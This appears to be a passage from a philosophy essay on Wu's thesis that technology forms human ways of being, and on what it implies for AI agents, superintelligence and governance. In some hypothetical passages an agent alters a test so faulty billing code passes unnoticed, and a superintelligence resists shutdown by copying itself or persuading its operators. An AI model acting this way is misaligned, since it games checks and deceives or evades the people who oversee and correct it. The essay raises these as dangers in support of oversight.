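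The right distance for viewing a painting does little to explain why cruelty is wrong. A pickpocket can read a crowd with great bodily skill, respond perfectly to its invitations, and still act wrongly. Liu would have to appeal to other kinds of invitation, such as a cry for help, and explain why they should take priority over an open handbag.

### Building morality into things

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that artefacts mediate people's moral actions and decisions, so designers should take responsibility for how their products do this. One of his examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which presents the fetus as a patient and can confront the parents with a decision about abortion that they would not otherwise have had to make. A simpler case is the speed bump, which gets drivers to slow down whether or not they care about the people who live on the street.

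Liu has criticised Verbeek for years. In *Can Technical Artifacts Be Moral Agents?* (2017), he argues that Verbeek's dispute with his critics over whether artefacts can be "moral agents" seems to be mainly about words. He adds that Verbeek's theory still divides the world into subjects and objects, a division Verbeek himself attacks. Liu's 2023 paper describes a problem of "moral suspension". A device that stands between a person and the world, as in Ihde's account, can separate people's actions from their consequences. Liu thinks designers who follow Verbeek and build morality into particular situations only simulate it.

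Liu considers one remedy from the *Zhuangzi*, the Daoist classic, in which an old gardener waters his plants from a jar and refuses a labour-saving well-sweep for fear of what it would do to his heart. Liu judges this too difficult to apply universally. He recommends a Confucian mean, in which people accept that technologies shape their moral thinking but also step back from them to pursue long-term moral goals. The gardener's jar is also a technology, so the story illustrates Wu's thesis.

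In the book, as Wu summarises it, Liu argues that attempts to guide conduct by design will eventually fail unless designers understand the body's own norms. This is too strong as a prediction. Speed bumps slow down drivers who aren't thinking about children crossing, and they work through the body, with a jolt. Liu has a better case if he means that such drivers learn nothing. They speed up again after the last bump, whereas a driver in the habit of looking out for children slows down without one. Liu objects on similar grounds to biomedical moral enhancement, the use of medical means to make people more moral. According to Wu, he thinks it would deprive people of the process of acquiring virtue and leave them with monotonous reactions.

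### Shaping and determining

People design, buy, regulate and sometimes ban their tools, which gives some reason to doubt that technology has any autonomy. This is a strong objection to the claim that technology determines what people do, meaning that once a technology exists the outcome follows whatever anyone decides. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that technology shapes choices by changing which options people have, notice and want. Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, treats whether technology is neutral and whether humans control it as separate questions. He denies that technology is neutral but still holds that people can choose between different technologies.

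By the early 1970s Dutch cities were filling up with cars, much as American ones had. After protests over the number of children dying on the roads, and the oil crisis of 1973, Dutch authorities began to build many more cycle paths, and today the Dutch make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. The car did not determine how the Dutch would travel, but it did shape what they had to decide, since a city without cars doesn't need separate cycle paths.

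Wu's words support the claim that technology shapes people's choices, but they don't commit him to the stronger claim that it determines them. His wording sometimes leans towards determinism, as when he calls punctuality the "result" of technological transformation and speaks of technology's powerful leading force. But he grants technology only "a certain" autonomy, and the verb he uses of the clock (促使) means that it prompted people to form the idea of being on time. When he does say that something determined an outcome, he means the conditions behind the Bauhaus style, above all the need to house most people quickly and cheaply. His advice to look for an appropriate way of life would also be pointless if technology had already determined how people live.

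Liu observes that designers can plan what a technology is for more easily than they can predict its social and psychological effects, which limits people's choice over technology but doesn't eliminate it. In 1980 the British writer David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma. People could easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, it is hard to change.

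Philosophical Disquisitions reasonably points out that everyone involved in designing and using a technology has some say in its moral significance, but some have much more than others. A worker who leaves her watch at home still has to follow the timetable. The officials who could change the timetable also grew up with clocks, and when they regulate the railways, they ask for punctual trains.

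## What the thesis implies for artificial intelligence

Statements by Wu about artificial intelligence (AI) are hard to find. On 19 February 2025, he presented his translation of Otto Neugebauer's *The Exact Sciences in Antiquity* at his department's weekly seminar. In the discussion, a student mentioned using AI to restore ancient texts, and a colleague urged historians of science to make good use of AI in their research. Wu then gave his opinion, according to the department's yearbook, 清华大学科学史系's *科学史系 2025 年年鉴* (2026), but the yearbook doesn't record what it was. The journal paper and conference talks it lists for him that year are about experimental science, Copernicus and Newton. Two of his colleagues were more active on AI. Lu Bolin published a newspaper article about AI that confidently talks nonsense, and Liu Xiao taught an undergraduate course on AI from a humanities perspective.

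None of this shows what Wu thinks about the risks of AI, its effects on work and education, or its regulation. His thesis has implications for AI, but these are inferences that he might not accept.

### From technical beings to AI

If people's techniques form their way of living, AI changes what people are as well as what they can do. Evidence for this has to be a habit or an aim that arose with the technology, as Wu thinks punctuality arose with the clock, so a program that saves an accountant an hour isn't enough.

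So far there is more evidence about AI's effect on people's abilities than on their aims. 赵 (Zhao Yutong, 2026), in *聪明的AI，会像司马光一样“砸缸”吗？*, reports on a public discussion at Renmin University in Beijing and cites a 2025 MIT Media Lab study in which students who relied heavily on ChatGPT showed weaker neural connectivity and remembered less. The study had only 54 participants, and it is hardly surprising that a brain does less while a machine does the writing. Better evidence for Wu would be a change in the students' aims, for example if they came to see an essay as something to obtain and no longer as a way of working out what they thought.

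Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at Renmin, asked the audience whether people whose brains change as they get used to the technology are upgrading themselves or going backwards. Wu's thesis implies that there was never a human untouched by technology to go back to. But people can still lose something worth keeping, so the thesis doesn't settle Zeng's question.

If the thesis is right, the phrase "humans against machines" is also misleading, because it assumes that humans could compete without machines of their own. Wei and Ma mention the taxi drivers who have repeatedly boycotted driverless taxis in Chinese cities. Those drivers use cars themselves, and many find passengers through phone apps. Their dispute is with a company that uses different technology. People could still come into conflict with a machine, however much they relied on technology themselves, if a system resisted its operators'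 attempts to switch it off.

An ethics of AI that only counts harms and benefits would be incomplete for a related reason. A technology can change the standards people use to judge what is a harm or a benefit. Suppose a school lets AI write every first draft and asks ten years later whether its pupils have lost anything. Teachers who learned to think by drafting will say yes, while teachers who grew up with the system may not see what is missing. Someone who judges policies purely by their results can correctly reply that a lost skill is one more harm to include in the total. But she still has to decide which teachers' judgement of the loss to use, and she can't use the total to decide because it depends on that choice.

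Chinese public discussion often describes AI as a tool. Wen Ping (2026), a pseudonymous commentator in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, titled an essay "Let technology always be humans' tool". The same month, in the *People's Daily* interview *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* (2026), the AI professor Zhu Konglin said that AI is neither good nor evil in itself and must always serve people and never rule them. This sounds like the instrumental view, which Wu rejects.

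Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, points out that "AI plays a supporting role" is a claim about how things ought to be, not how they are. Read as a description, it conflicts with Wu's thesis, because tools that form their users do more than support them. It can still stand as a rule for designers and governments, since people formed by their tools can insist on being in charge.

### An agent that works for a day

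A programmer asks an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps, to move her company's billing software to a new database. The job would take her a full day. The agent reads the code, plans the work, writes the changes, runs the tests and corrects its mistakes while she does something else. By late 2026, agents often complete software jobs of this length.

Zeng nevertheless told the audience at Renmin that AI is still a tool and doesn't even count as an assistant. This is out of date as a description of what agents get done, since people expect a good assistant to finish a day's work from a single request. His reason still has some force. He said that AI told to learn something does so at once, whereas a child asks why she should. The billing agent may ask the programmer which database she prefers, but she supplies the reason for doing the job at all.

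Zeng's other example is the story of Sima Guang, a boy of the Song dynasty who, without being told to, smashed a water vat to save a drowning playmate. In Zeng's view, he acted from a moral intuition that grew out of his own experience of danger, and developers don't train AI in that way. Zeng's team is trying to get AI to develop something similar by interacting with its surroundings. An agent that did so might notice, without being asked, that the new billing code overcharged pensioners. It would be more useful than an ordinary tool, but it would also be harder to describe as a tool.

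The agent doesn't fit Heidegger's account of the hammer very well. The programmer isn't absorbed in working through the agent, because she isn't doing the work, and she isn't inspecting the agent either. Wei and Ma propose another way of dealing with devices, alongside readiness-to-hand and presence-at-hand, which they call 挂念, having something on one's mind. They apply it to the smartphone, which stays present to its owner even when she isn't using it. It also describes the programmer wondering at lunch whether the tests have passed.

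A coding agent can run unattended, as central heating does. A simple thermostat only switches the boiler on and off, but the agent also makes choices about how to do the work. When a test fails, it can repair the code or alter the test so that the faulty code passes. A programmer doing the job herself would face that choice, but when the agent does the job, she may never learn that the choice arose.

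When Wu grants technology a certain autonomy and power to act, he means that it changes people, as his clock does without carrying out any task on its own initiative. The agent could finish the programmer's job and leave her habits unchanged, so its independence at work is not evidence for Wu's thesis. A change in her would be evidence, for example if she began to plan her days around what she could delegate, or to judge colleagues by how well they instruct agents rather than how well they write code.

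An AI agent can be part of a human way of being and also act alongside humans. A sheepdog works out of the shepherd's sight and makes its own decisions, yet herding with dogs is a human way of living. A programmer can live with AI agents in a similar way. But a sheepdog also has a life of its own, including hunger and fear, which an account of the shepherd's way of being doesn't cover. Wu's thesis is about how humans exist, so it doesn't help determine whether an AI agent has anything comparable.

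### Is there a break between tool and agent?

Yang, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans, would no longer belong to the human way of being. He opposes the idea that AI progresses continuously to superintelligence by becoming a better tool. Like Heidegger, he begins with the instrumental definition of technology, but he argues that it can't simply be extended to AI. He describes three breaks. The first is technical, in which a tool becomes an agent. The second is philosophical, in which superintelligent agents become knowers whose knowledge no longer rests on human bodily experience. The third concerns existence itself, where a "leap" replaces an "upgrade".

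The phrase "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级) comes from the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. As Yang explains it, an invention can open up new possible lives and so revolutionise people's way of being (存在方式), the same term Wu uses in his formula. To this extent Yang supports Wu, since clocks, writing and present-day AI could all count as upgrades. The leap to superintelligence is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because a superintelligence would be a new agent and an "other" to humans. Yang considers it hasty to treat this as simply another case of Ihde's alterity relation, like swearing at a phone. If he is right, Wu's thesis could remain true of humans but leave out the most important fact about superintelligence, which is that it would be an agent itself.

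Some of Yang's evidence comes from RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that controls a robot and could, among other things, select an object to use as an improvised hammer. Yang takes such abilities as signs of a degree of subjecthood. Like Heidegger's carpenter, the robot picks out an object by what it is good for. But the robot has no use for the roof, and the need behind the work is still a human one, as it is with the billing agent.

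The growth of agents' abilities doesn't clearly show where a tool became an agent either, since the length of job they can finish has risen gradually from minutes to hours to a day. Yang can reply that gradual growth may still cross a threshold. He compares the development of AI to bubbles bursting in boiling water, and steady heating does bring water to the boil. He also calls his argument philosophical speculation about future possibilities, which fairly describes the leap.

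### Has a post-human era begun?

Wei and Ma argue that AI has not transformed daily life. They accept that people and devices are growing together, and they even describe someone who works with generative AI as one module of a system rather than its absolute master. But they argue that new AI products still depend on older digital media. Their example is the Rabbit R1, a pocket AI device released in 2024, which in their view did little more than a phone's voice assistant. They also deny that AI systems are fully autonomous subjects, since these systems depend on instructions and serve human purposes.

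Part of this case has become weaker since they submitted the paper in May 2025. A gadget from 2024 is poor evidence about agents that do a day's work. The point about instructions was never strong, because an employee who follows instructions is still a subject. Li Dehao of the Guangdong Digital Industry Research Institute observes in the *People's Daily* interview that some businesses have begun to give agents long-term goals, such as running an operation by themselves and continually bringing in revenue, which weakens the point further. The point about purposes holds up better, because the revenue is for the owners and the agent has no use for it.

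Wei and Ma's conclusion fits Wu's thesis, which implies that a programmer who depends on AI is a technical being like other humans, not a successor to them. But Wei and Ma leave open that a post-human era may come later, and the thesis makes it hard to see how it could. If techniques make people human, more techniques could not make them anything else, and nobody would have a criterion for recognising the change.

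Drawing on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, Wei and Ma also argue that technology remodels human abilities rather than simply enhancing them, as is usually claimed, because a gain in one often comes with a loss in another. Online platforms, for instance, made almost any fact easy to find but left people less to imagine. Stiegler held that humans and their technics came into being together, so neither came first and produced the other. This is a stronger claim than any Wu makes in his 2013 interview, and it supports his thesis. On this view, programmers already kept much of their memory in manuals, notes and old versions of the code, so AI isn't replacing an unaided mind.

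In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, Thomson (2025) asks how technology is transforming "us and our worlds" and what people should do about it. He looks to Heidegger's response to the atomic age for help with newer technologies. He assumes, as Wu argues, that technology transforms people as well as their circumstances. In earlier books, Thomson interprets enframing as a drive to optimise everything, including people. This suggests a danger in the billing job even if the agent works perfectly. The programmer may compare her day with the agent's and come to see herself as a slower and more expensive supply of code.

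Wu would look for the cause of her attitude in what working with agents had done to her. Heidegger would say that companies built such agents because they already saw work as output to be ordered on demand. Redesigning the agent might therefore help if Wu is right, but would probably change little if Heidegger is.

### Safety and governance

Many proposals for AI safety rely on a person who checks what a system does. If Wu's thesis is right, the technology changes that person too. A programmer can spot a doctored test because she has spent years writing tests. If agents write all the tests from now on, her successors may have the authority to reject an agent's work without the skill to judge it. Out of a similar concern, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation can erode their skill. A regulator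 who took Wu's thesis seriously would ask how reviewers keep their skills, as well as whether a review takes place.

His claim that no inventor can foresee exactly what a technology will bring also supports introducing AI in stages. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei propose a procedure of this kind in *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development from the Perspective of Science Culture*. They argue that people ought not to do everything AI makes possible, and they recommend assessing AI before making decisions about it, adapting governance as the technology changes, and reconsidering those decisions periodically.

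Such a procedure needs standards, and Wang and Zhang offer some. One is that people should still have a use. An assessor could apply this to the programmer by asking whether she is still needed for any work. Another is that people's natural instincts should be protected. This standard fits badly with Wu's thesis, because if humans have no nature that is complete before they act, instinct alone can't set the limit.

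The thesis provides no way to decide which systems to build or stop, because clocks, cars, AI agents and nerve gas are all the work of technical beings. Wu's advice to look for a way of life appropriate to one's time and place at least requires a judgement, but it leaves open who should make it and what would count against a system. The thesis also doesn't support the argument that restricting AI goes against human nature, since eating is part of human life too and governments ban poisonous food.

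The thesis is also of little help with systems that act against people's wishes. Yang discusses what might happen if people tried to shut down a superintelligence. People readily throw away a broken tool, but a superintelligence might copy itself elsewhere or persuade them to leave it running. This danger doesn't depend on any change in what humans are, and dealing with it requires tests, limits on access and reliable ways to switch systems off. Yang hopes that a superintelligence would shut itself down when asked. He also suggests that people may be able to offer it only unconditional trust, like Abraham's trust in God, but trusting a system that way would be reckless if it controlled a power grid.

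Wu's colleague Hu Yilin, co-author of the paper on Heidegger and freedom, criticises efforts to make AI obedient. 清华大学科学史系's *科学史系 2024 年年鉴* (2025) summarises a seminar talk he gave in January 2024. He argued that accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and alignment researchers, who try to make AI do what people intend, both treat machines as new slaves. In his view, this keeps people thinking about labour in terms of masters and slaves, when they should be moving towards an economy of creativity and enjoyment. The yearbook doesn't attribute this view to Wu. It may be a good criticism of how people think about work, but it doesn't weaken the case for alignment. Wanting an AI agent to leave a programmer's tests alone is like wanting a car's brakes to work, and neither amounts to treating a machine as a slave.

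Zhu also asks who is responsible when an AI system makes a bad decision. Suppose the agent did alter the test, and the company overcharged ten thousand customers. Following Wu's approach, we would trace the error through the agent, the programmer who had stopped reading code, and the company that had rewarded her for speed. That would help the company prevent the next error, but a court would still need liability rules to decide who owes the customers their money.
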